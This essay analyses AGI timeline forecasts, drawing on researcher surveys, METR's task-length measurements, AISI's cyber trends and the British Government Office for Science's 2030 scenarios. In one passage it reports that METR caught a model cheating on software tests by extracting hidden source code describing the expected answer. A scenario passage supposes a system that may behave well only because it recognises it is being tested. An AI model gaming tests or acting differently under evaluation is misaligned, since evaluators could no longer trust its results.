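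People often cite this result as evidence that researchers think AGI is distant. That doesn't follow, because a respondent may think that current methods will fail and that better ones will arrive soon. A poll by the publication Cybernews suggests that some researchers believe exactly this. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the answers of 103 researchers in October 2026. Of these, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, which adds up to 66%. If everyone answered both questions, the groups must overlap by at least

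52.4 + 66 − 100 = 18.4%.

So, at a minimum, nearly a fifth of the sample thought both that AGI requires a breakthrough and that it would arrive within five years or already had.

The poll is too small to support many conclusions about researchers in general, but it illustrates how much the answer can depend on the definition of AGI. Cybernews asked about a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Two-thirds of respondents said such a system would arrive within five years or already had. A few months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had given 2050 as the date for a system that beats top professionals in every non-physical occupation.

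What counts as "current approaches" also changes over time. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from training models to reason at length before they answer. Some AAAI respondents might count that as more scaling, and others as one of the new ideas they had said were needed.

### Whether past errors make the AGI dates too late

Forecasters have repeatedly expected AI milestones later than they came. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and subject experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The institute has since concluded that benchmark results suggest the median expert on its current panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

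A group that expected AGI early did better. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, scored 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. AI Digest ran the survey and recruited respondents mainly through X and its monthly newsletter. They were largely junior, and half expected HLMI by 2030, so they do not represent AI researchers.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
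|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

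Respondents' forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. They were 20 points too low on Cybench and somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents had better information than others, because OpenAI announced o3 during the survey period and several starting scores jumped.

In Epoch AI's results, people who expected HLMI by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than others in the group, but were no more accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. These results cover only one year of benchmarks and do not show that either camp understands AI progress better, so they do not support moving the researchers' 2042 date towards the earlier ones.

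Epoch AI points out that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about what they measure. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree largely about how closely benchmark scores track progress towards high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). HLMI also requires machines to be able to do every task, so its date depends on whichever task they learn last. Researchers' forecasts for mathematics contests could be years too late even if their forecasts for surgery or plumbing are right.

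The revenue result is harder for sceptics to dismiss. If benchmark scores were rising without the models becoming more useful, revenue should have been lower than expected. Instead, it was nearly twice the median forecast of a group that already expected very fast progress. But companies can earn a great deal from systems that help people with their work, well before those systems can do all of it.

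The researchers' revisions are better evidence that their forecasts have been too late. Between 2016 and 2024, their expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Forecasters who use information well should sometimes move their dates later, but these researchers have moved theirs earlier every time. However, they have made only three revisions, the first of them tiny, and the fall in the Metaculus medians looked just as steady before it reversed. People have also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked, and 18 years is within that range.

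It seems reasonable to treat 2042 as somewhat late, though nobody can estimate from this record by how much. Grace asks readers of the *FAQ* to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. Moving the date several years earlier would match the hopes of an official who wanted AGI in the late 2030s. It would still be much later than the date given by an official who said in 2024 that HLMI would probably exist by 2027. The researchers had put the chance of that at 10%, less than a fifth of what "probably" implies.

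## What measurements of task length showed

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures what AI models can do by finding how long a task can get before they usually fail at it. People who argue that AGI is close often share its chart of the results. METR published the first version on 19 March 2025, so officials could not have cited it in 2023 or 2024, but could have by May 2025.

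### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, most of them in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing financial trades, with a target of 30 times the original speed.

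METR then timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. These professionals averaged about five years' experience but had no prior knowledge of the project. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times. For 21 tasks, METR used its researchers' estimates instead.

Next, METR ran each model about eight times on every task and counted each run as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results. Its formula can be rearranged as

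chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1 ÷ 2. The time horizon is therefore the length of task that the model completes half the time. It isn't the time the model spends working, which may be only minutes.

METR also finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizons were four to six times as long as these 80% horizons. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86, and a model with a one-hour 50% horizon completes 80% of 12-minute tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on LessWrong, reported that GPT-5's published horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% when OpenAI released the model in August 2025.

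Many jobs need a success rate well above 80%, but METR had too few tasks to measure rates that high. A rough estimate can be made from the idea in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a model has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task. Doubling a task's length would then square the chance of success, and a model that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. This is probably an overestimate, because the same assumption puts the 80% horizon at a third of the 50% horizon, while METR found it to be a quarter to a sixth.

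A 50% success rate is poor for an employee, but METR's professional testers did about as well on unfamiliar problems. They succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at its two sets of longer tasks.

### The horizons from 2023 to 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and re-measured models released since 2023. The first five rows below use that version or rounded figures from METR's chart. The last two are later readings.

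| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Reading published May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Some of these figures differ from those first published. The March 2025 version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of about 50 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214 when METR changed the tasks.

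METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a modelling error, and a correction in March cut recent models' values by up to 20%. The January figures in the table predate the correction. A 20% cut is about a third of one doubling and delays any projected date by one to two months, so it hardly affects the trend.

The larger uncertainty is at the top of the scale. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." A test can set an upper limit on a model's ability only if it includes tasks the model fails, and recent models complete most of METR's. Only five of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite would take a person 16 hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks and estimated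 how long the rest would take. It tracks the results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it treats any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

Cheating has made the newest figures less reliable. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR did not consider either figure reliable.

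METR has since turned to other tests. In September, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and an exercise in judging conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

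### From one hour to a working month

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of 167 hours, roughly a person's working month. Anyone could have done a simple version of the calculation in spring 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour, and getting from 1 to 167 takes

log₂(167) ≈ 7.4 doublings.

The paper's doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months. At that rate, 7.4 doublings take about 1,530 days, or just over four years. Counting from the model's release in February 2025 gives May 2029. METR's central estimate was mid-2029.

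The answer depends heavily on the doubling time, and estimates of it changed several times. The table uses the same starting point throughout and varies only the doubling time.

| Doubling time | When readers had it | Working month reached |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days, the trend since 2019 | Spring 2025 | May 2029 |
| 3–5 months, a possible speed-up in 2024 | Spring 2025 | End of 2026 to March 2028 |
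| 135 days, progress during 2025 | August 2025 | November 2027 |
| 89 days, the trend since 2024 | January 2026 | December 2026 |
| 4.2 months | May 2026 | September 2027 |

The 135-day doubling time comes from Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, which also gave 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. The 89-day doubling time comes from METR's Time Horizon 1.1, which also gave 196 days for the whole period since 2019, so the long-run and recent trends now implied very different dates. The 4.2-month doubling time is an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) for METR's 80% horizon.

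Careful readers had some warning of the faster rate in spring 2025. According to *METR time horizons*, a later LessWrong post, METR's original report noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but on only six data points. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the faster trend held, a one-month horizon would probably arrive in 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in this because it rested on seven models. An official could reasonably have mentioned the possibility, but METR's evidence was far too weak to present December 2026 as the expected date.

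The slow trend implied a horizon of a little over four hours by May 2026, but that month METR published an estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The models METR measured had gone from one hour to 16, which is four doublings, in under 15 months, or at least one doubling every 110 days. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15. Less than two months later, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

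It is unclear whether any model has reached a task length of one working month (167 hours) by late 2026. The higher estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would exceed that, but only if METR accepted solutions the model got by cheating. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend to a working year of 2,000 hours but, following METR's rule, leaves out every model with a horizon above 16 hours. Its projected dates therefore rely on older models and don't show how fast the newest ones are improving.

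### Why the trend gives no date for AGI

Getting an AGI date from the chart requires choosing a task length that would amount to AGI. METR chose a month partly because the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people, given a month for each task, would surpass humans at founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Ngo meant tasks of every kind, but Kwa and colleagues point out that they measured only software and research tasks. They also note that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon.

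Choosing a different task length or success rate would move the date by years. Going from tasks that take a working month to tasks that take a working year requires another 3.6 doublings, which adds two years at one doubling every 207 days. Requiring an 80% success rate adds 14 to 18 months. If the trend of spring 2025 had held, models would not have completed month-long software tasks 80% of the time until the second half of 2030.

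Even so, many people took the chart as a forecast of AGI. In May 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected to treating METR's results as confirmation of AGI within five years, and argued that they were, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That was a fair reading of the headline trend, which implied a horizon of only about ten hours by the end of 2026. Anyone who expected AGI by then had to believe that progress would speed up a great deal, or that software tasks understated what AI could do.

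Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care METR had taken with its tasks but objected to using the time a person needs as the measure of how hard a task is for a machine. Models do fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve at a glance, and they quickly finish some work that would take people days. Within METR's suite, though, the time a task took people accounted for about 83% of the variation in models' average success rates. Human time is therefore a good guide to difficulty in that suite, but this result doesn't show that it is a good guide for other work, such as teaching or surgery.

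The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian later found a problem with the scale, described in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They reanalysed results from 26 AIs and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent progress from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was therefore easier to achieve than it appears on this scale. The speed-up since then is harder to explain this way, because it happened above 30 minutes, where difficulty rose steadily.

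The tasks are also tidier than most work. A computer can mark all of them, and none requires dealing with other people or agents. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of human testers so small and biased, that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

METR scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

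A constant error in the measured horizons would delay the trend without changing its rate. If every horizon were ten times too long, models would reach any given task length 3.3 doublings later, which is less than two years at the 207-day rate. An error that grows as models improve would be a far bigger problem because it would make the rate itself wrong, and METR's tasks are probably not messy enough to rule it out.

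### Evidence from OpenAI's own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's coding agents got better at real internal research tasks between March and October. Their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

METR's formula can turn these rates into a rough horizon. If every task in a band is assumed to take the band's geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), the October figures give a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. That is far below the 16 hours or more that METR had measured for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on its own tasks several months earlier. The March figures give about 50 minutes, so OpenAI's horizon doubled roughly every five months. Two points are too few for a reliable curve, but they suggest that AI was improving at real research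 almost as fast as on METR's tasks, from a much lower level.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap is also widening. He compares 80% horizons and finds that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The rough calculation above partly supports his argument. It implies that the 80% horizon rose from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, so the agents became much better at tasks they sometimes complete but hardly better at doing shorter ones reliably. But these figures are for tasks much shorter than any in OpenAI's two bands and could easily be wrong.

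Part of the gap may come from whose working time is measured. In a small experiment on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. METR's suite measures task length by the time a newcomer needs. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced researcher who knows the code, its 2.2 hours might correspond to 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale. This could explain the whole gap at 50%, but not a 33-fold gap at 80%.

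Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. This variation isn't visible in a single horizon for "AI research", and far more would be lost in a single horizon for all cognitive work.

In an earlier METR trial, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. METR now considers that trial's method unreliable, so its result is weak evidence about current tools.

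METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and found stronger effects there. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they were right about their own tasks, Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, and human researchers still directed the work.

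### The British government's own measurements

Governments have also begun to measure task length. AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, tests models before and after release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems, in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Jade Leung, the Prime Minister's AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer, called the findings "the most robust public evidence from a government body so far".

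In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. The revision raised the implied growth from just under threefold a year to nearly sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it was unclear whether they represented a new, faster trend.

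AISI's cyber tasks are weaker evidence about AGI than METR's broader suite, which is itself limited evidence. They cover a narrow field, and computer security may suit AI unusually well because a program can often check whether an attack has worked. But AISI and METR used largely separate tests, and both had to shorten their estimated doubling times within a year, so the speed-up is unlikely to come only from METR's choice of tasks. Officials who spoke in 2025 had little of this evidence, and those who relied on the published trends would have expected slower progress on such tasks than AI then made.

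## British government scenarios for 2030, written in 2023 and revised in 2026

The Government Office for Science gives scientific advice to British ministers and departments. It wrote about AGI in a paper of October 2023, in five scenarios for 2030 prepared at about the same time, and in five new scenarios in June 2026. It never committed to a date for AGI or said how likely AGI was by 2030, but its view of what AI might do by then changed a great deal. Only one of the first five scenarios had a system that seemed to be AGI, while three of the new scenarios have a system that meets the office's own definition of AGI.

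### What the office wrote about AGI in October 2023

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2025) is the current web version of the October 2023 paper. The government consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The paper defines AGI as a machine's ability to achieve "human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks". This is an easier target than the high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the AI Impacts surveys, which covers every task. Unlike Metaculus's harder question, it doesn't require robotics.

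The office mostly reported other people's views on timing. In surveys from 2011 to 2022, the dates given for a 50% chance of human-level AI ranged from 2040 to 2068. Some public surveys and prediction platforms gave much earlier dates for AGI. The experts the office consulted gave dates from 2025 to 2070, or said it would never happen. Several who worked at leading AI companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years (2028 to 2033). The office added that these experts were not a representative sample.

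The office named the sources it borrowed from. It cited AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys, several older studies, the forecasting platform Metaculus, and an article by the sceptic Gary Marcus. Its listed contributors include Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, and academics such as Michael Wooldridge and Shannon Vallor.

The office reported the companies' dates without adopting them, and it also gave readers a reason to distrust the earliest ones. Many of the people who said AGI was imminent had a commercial interest in it, and independent experts generally couldn't examine the companies' models. The office thought it "highly likely" that commercial incentives influenced what industry figures said, in public and in private.

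The office chose not to give a probability for AGI. The UK government paper reproduces the probability scale that British intelligence analysts use, and the office used the scale's terms for other predictions. It considered it "almost certain" (95–100%) that the most advanced models would become more capable over the next few years, provided their developers still had the data, computing power, money and skills. It considered it "highly likely" (80–90%) that a few companies would build these models. It described AGI only as "not inevitable", which is consistent with any probability below 100%.

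The office was cautious because it thought forecasts often underestimated or overestimated technological progress, and that surveys of experts used different definitions and sometimes small or biased samples. It also doubted that AGI was the right thing to forecast. A model's risks depend on what it can do and how people use it, so a system could be dangerous while failing at many things people find easy. And since experts define AGI differently, they would probably disagree about whether a given system had reached it.

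### The forecasts available in autumn 2023

The office's range of 2040 to 2068 was a fair summary of the surveys on human-level AI, but the office left out two figures that would have changed the impression the range gave.

The office cited the weaker of two Metaculus questions on AGI, which it had looked up that October, but gave no date from it. In July 2023, the median was January 2026. Printing that date beside the survey results would have misled readers, because the question's four tests fall well short of the office's definition of AGI. The harder question would have been a better comparison. Its median was October 2031, more than eight years before the earliest survey date, so even by that measure the office was right that forecasters expected AGI "much sooner".

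In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, which the office cited, researchers also gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2164. The office's range leaves out this later forecast, which makes researchers seem more confident of early AGI than their answers as a whole suggest.

AI Impacts was collecting responses to its next survey of researchers when the office published its paper. The survey's new date for HLMI was 2047, well within the office's range, and the responses implied about a 17% chance of HLMI by 2030. Metaculus forecasters' median date for the harder question was October 2031, so they must have put the chance of meeting its criteria by 2030 at somewhat under 50%.

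The office could therefore have written that informed groups put the chance of something like AGI by 2030 at between about a sixth and nearly a half. The survey results came out in January 2024, the month printed at the front of the office's full scenario report. The range was too wide to settle much, but a department could have learned from it that AGI by 2030 was neither a fringe idea nor the expected outcome.

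### The first five scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) came out in April 2025, more than a year after the date on it. Shorter versions of the same scenarios had appeared in the October 2023 paper, so they should be judged against forecasts made in 2023.

The office began with five things that were both important and uncertain: how capable AI would be, who would control and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. It described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, which gave

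2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

combinations. After the office removed those that made little sense, 13 remained. Experts then voted for the ones they thought most diverse and interesting, and the office wrote up five.

The upper extreme for capability was "initial AGI", a system that could set its own goals, improve itself and act without human input, including in the physical world. The lower extreme was gradual improvement in systems that respond to requests under human supervision. Two scenarios scored the maximum of five for capability.

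In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a large technology company claims to have built AGI as 2030 approaches. Some people doubt the claim, but the evidence seems to support it. The system can work on one task for days or weeks and can do almost anything without being trained for it specifically. It passes the agreed safety checks, but nobody can test it in every use, and evaluators can't tell whether it behaves well only because it has recognised the test.

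In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers come close to AGI in the late 2020s by combining several narrower systems into agents that can plan and complete a wide range of tasks. The office didn't call these agents AGI, even though it gave this scenario the same capability score as its AGI scenario. The other three scenarios involve capable but specialised AI, moderately capable AI used by many different people and states, and AI that disappoints its investors.

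The experts voted for a varied set of scenarios, so the presence of AGI in one of the five does not mean the office gave it a 20% chance. The figure is close to the researchers' 17% only by coincidence. In the office's workshops, the experts thought high capability fitted best with weak safety, yet the AGI scenario, "Knife Edge", scores four out of five for safety. A set of five likely futures would probably have looked different.

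The office called a scenario "plausible" if the experts generally felt it could happen. The experts disagreed about "Knife Edge", which some thought implausible by 2030 and others thought plausible enough to plan for. The office also asked 32 members of the public, whose views were mixed too. Some of them found the scenario quite plausible given how quickly AI seemed to be developing.

The office came closest to giving a probability in its list of "wildcards", radical events it considered "possible, but not likely" by 2030. One was a superintelligence that improves itself until it exceeds all humans at all cognitive tasks. On the British scale, "not likely" could mean any probability below 55%, although the office presumably meant a much lower one.

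### The 2026 edition

The Government Office for Science developed *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) with the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The office kept its method but rewrote all five scenarios. The report's scope excludes estimates of how likely they are.

The new scenarios follow three paths, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off. Their summaries compare AI with people and don't use the term AGI. For both sets of scenarios, the table uses the office's 2023 definition of AGI, which is human-level performance or better across most cognitive tasks.

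| Edition | Scenario | Most capable AI by 2030 | AGI by the 2023 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Autonomous agents that do a wide range of tasks | Close |
| First | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Capable but fairly narrow systems | No |
| First | AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems | No |
| First | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Almost any cognitive task | Apparently |
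| First | AI Disappoints | Modest improvement on 2023 | No |
| 2026 | Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | No |
| 2026 | Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | No |
| 2026 | Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Yes |
| 2026 | Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth, from 2029 | Yes |
| 2026 | Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, from 2029 | Yes |

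The second edition also changed the capability scale. In the first edition, "initial AGI" received the top score. In the second, AI that matches an average person at most cognitive tasks scores three out of five, and the top score requires AI to beat experts at nearly all of them. The two scales don't correspond exactly, because the earlier top score also required self-improvement and physical action, but the cognitive ability it required would now score in the middle. "Take-Off" is also close to the superintelligence that the office had treated as a wildcard.

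The names of the three paths imply a conditional forecast. If "continued" means that AI keeps improving at its recent rate, the office thinks that rate would lead to AGI, by its 2023 definition, by 2030. The office doesn't say that the rate will continue, but this is the closest it came to giving its own date for AGI.

In July 2026, forecasters were slightly more cautious, with a median of October 2032 on Metaculus's harder question. They may have expected AI progress to slow, or they may have thought that AI would take longer to master building a model car than office work. By October, the median had moved to November 2030, roughly the date that the office's middle path implies. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts remained far more cautious, with a median of 2050 even assuming that AGI arrives this century, but their question was about AI that beats top professionals.

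In 2023, the Government Office for Science drew on surveys and interviews for its discussion of AGI. The introduction to the 2026 edition instead draws on measurements from METR and Epoch AI, the 2026 international report chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and a statement by Anthropic about the risk of misuse. None of these sources gives a date for AGI that the office could have adopted, so the dates in the scenarios seem to be its own judgement, formed with the experts it consulted.

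It handled the measurements carefully, but its choice of starting point makes progress look faster. It reported that the software tasks AI could complete about half the time had grown from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one every three months. But METR's figure for GPT-4, released in March 2023, was already 3.5 minutes. Starting there gives

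35 months ÷ 7.7 doublings ≈ 4.5 months

per doubling, which is close to AISI's estimate of 4.2 months for METR's more demanding 80% horizon.

For software, even the middle path is slower than the measured trend. By 2030, AI on that path can complete tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer. METR's time horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, about 3.8 doublings short of a 167-hour working month. It would reach that length in mid-2027 if it doubled every 4.2 months, or in spring 2028 at the seven-month doubling time since 2019. A later date is reasonable for the office's scenario because it was describing most cognitive work, with errors rare enough for people to trust the results. The office noted that METR's tasks are well structured and that the scenarios don't simply extend any one benchmark.

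### What the first scenarios got wrong

It is more useful to check whether events left the range the office had considered plausible than whether a particular scenario came true. At most one of the five incompatible futures can happen, and the office expected the real one to mix elements of several.

AI passed the 2030 endpoint of "AI Disappoints", the most cautious of the first scenarios, more than three years early. In that scenario, AI in 2030 still struggles with complex reasoning and high-quality video, usually needs close supervision, and works semi-autonomously only for the few organisations that have overcome practical problems. By June 2026, the office itself reported that AI systems reasoned before acting, worked with high autonomy and surpassed experts in some fields.

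The office raised its minimum capability level accordingly. In the new edition, even a capability score of one means AI substantially better than 2026's. In both slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, by which time AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. In the first edition, only the top three scenarios had AI that capable.

The office also changed its mind about how AI could reach human level. In "Knife Edge", the path to AGI begins with a major breakthrough in model architecture in 2025. In the 2026 edition, larger versions of existing architectures, more efficient algorithms and better software around the models are enough for AI to match most people at most cognitive tasks. Most respondents to the AAAI's 2025 survey doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough.

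"Knife Edge" describes a breakthrough in 2025 that ends fears that larger models will stop bringing improvements. This partly happened. OpenAI's reasoning models did much the same from late 2024, but through a new way of training and using models rather than a new architecture. The Government Office for Science published the full scenario in April 2025, after OpenAI had released the first of these models, so readers could already compare it with events.

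The Government Office for Science's early expectations now look too high in at least two areas. Its October 2023 paper, citing press reports about Google's plans, said that systems with better planning and memory should be available before 2024, but OpenAI's first reasoning model came about a year after the paper. In robotics, the scenario "AI Disrupts the Workforce" had AI controlling robots and vehicles across the economy by 2030, and "initial AGI" included acting in the physical world. In the office's middle path of 2026, robots do some work outside controlled settings but remain uncommon beyond industry. Both robotics accounts are imagined futures, so the change shows only that the office became less optimistic, and its earlier view may still prove right.

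"AI Disrupts the Workforce" also assumed that competition in the middle of the decade would focus on specialised models, partly because good data and data centres were scarce. By 2026, the office described single systems that handled text, images, sound and video and could work through problems in many fields. The scenario had underestimated how general the leading models would become, which matters more for AGI than an error about any particular skill.

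### What politicians said

On 26 October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave a speech on AI at the Royal Society in London. He said that losing control of a superintelligence was an extreme and very unlikely risk, that people need not lose sleep over it at that point, and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he also said the consequences could be serious enough to justify government action. He closely followed the October paper on this point, in which the office had written that the evidence was insufficient to rule out an existential threat and that many experts thought it very improbable.

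Sunak was speaking about superintelligence, not AGI, and gave no date, so his remarks can't be compared with forecasts of when AGI will arrive. They were precautionary, as was a minister's written answer to Parliament in January 2026, which said that AGI "must be taken seriously" but didn't say when the government expected it.

In February 2026 a peer who was not speaking for the government went further, telling the House of Lords that most experts predicted AGI between 2040 and 2045. The newest survey results then available, from October 2023, gave later dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. The median for Metaculus's harder question was earlier than the peer's range, in the early 2030s.

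In December 2024, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, which did fall inside the range. The peer was therefore close to what researchers believed, but not because of that survey, which AI Impacts didn't publish until September 2026.

"Most experts predict" is a less accurate description, because the 50% date is an average of widely spread forecasts. In the 2023 survey, the averaged chance of HLMI was 20% by 2031 and 50% by 2047. A straight line between them rises by

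30 ÷ 16 ≈ 1.9 points a year,

so the chance of HLMI arriving between 2040 and 2045 was only about 9%. The researchers put more than a third of their probability before that period and more than half after it. A listener who took the peer literally would have thought that experts agreed on a narrow range, and might have concluded that nothing need happen before 2040.

### Whether scenarios can be ahead or behind

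A scenario without a probability doesn't predict AGI earlier or later than forecasters do. By including "Knife Edge" among its scenarios, the office claimed only that AGI by 2030 was possible. In 2023, Metaculus forecasters and the average AI researcher would have agreed, though some of the experts the office had consulted would not have.

A set of scenarios can still lag behind expert opinion if it omits a possibility that forecasters take seriously. The first set did reasonably well on AGI by this test, since it included a scenario in which AGI arrived before 2030, although at least one of the experts had given a date as early as 2025. It was weaker at the low end, where it allowed for less progress by 2030 than AI had already made by 2026.

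The 2026 scenarios may not allow for human-level AI arriving early enough. The only year they give for it is 2029. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave the harder question a 25% chance of resolving by 26 March 2028 and a 50% chance by 8 November 2030. Linear interpolation between those dates gives about a 32% chance before 2029. The office published its scenarios four months before this forecast, so it couldn't have taken the forecast into account. AI that reached human level in 2028 could still lead to one of the worlds the office describes for 2030. But a department using the scenarios to plan for 2028 would have no example of AGI arriving that early.

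One argument for leaving out probabilities is that they would be hard to interpret. The office wanted departments to test policies against the scenarios, so it wrote each one as if the British government would take no new action on AI. In the first edition it called such inaction implausible, so it doesn't expect any of the scenarios to happen as written.

Even if ministers knew for certain that AI would match most people by 2030, they would still not know whether to prepare for "Augmented Growth" or "Transformation Economy", because AI is equally capable in both scenarios. In the first, people stay involved in most work and unemployment remains stable. In the second, most companies automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, and unemployment rises to the level of a recession.

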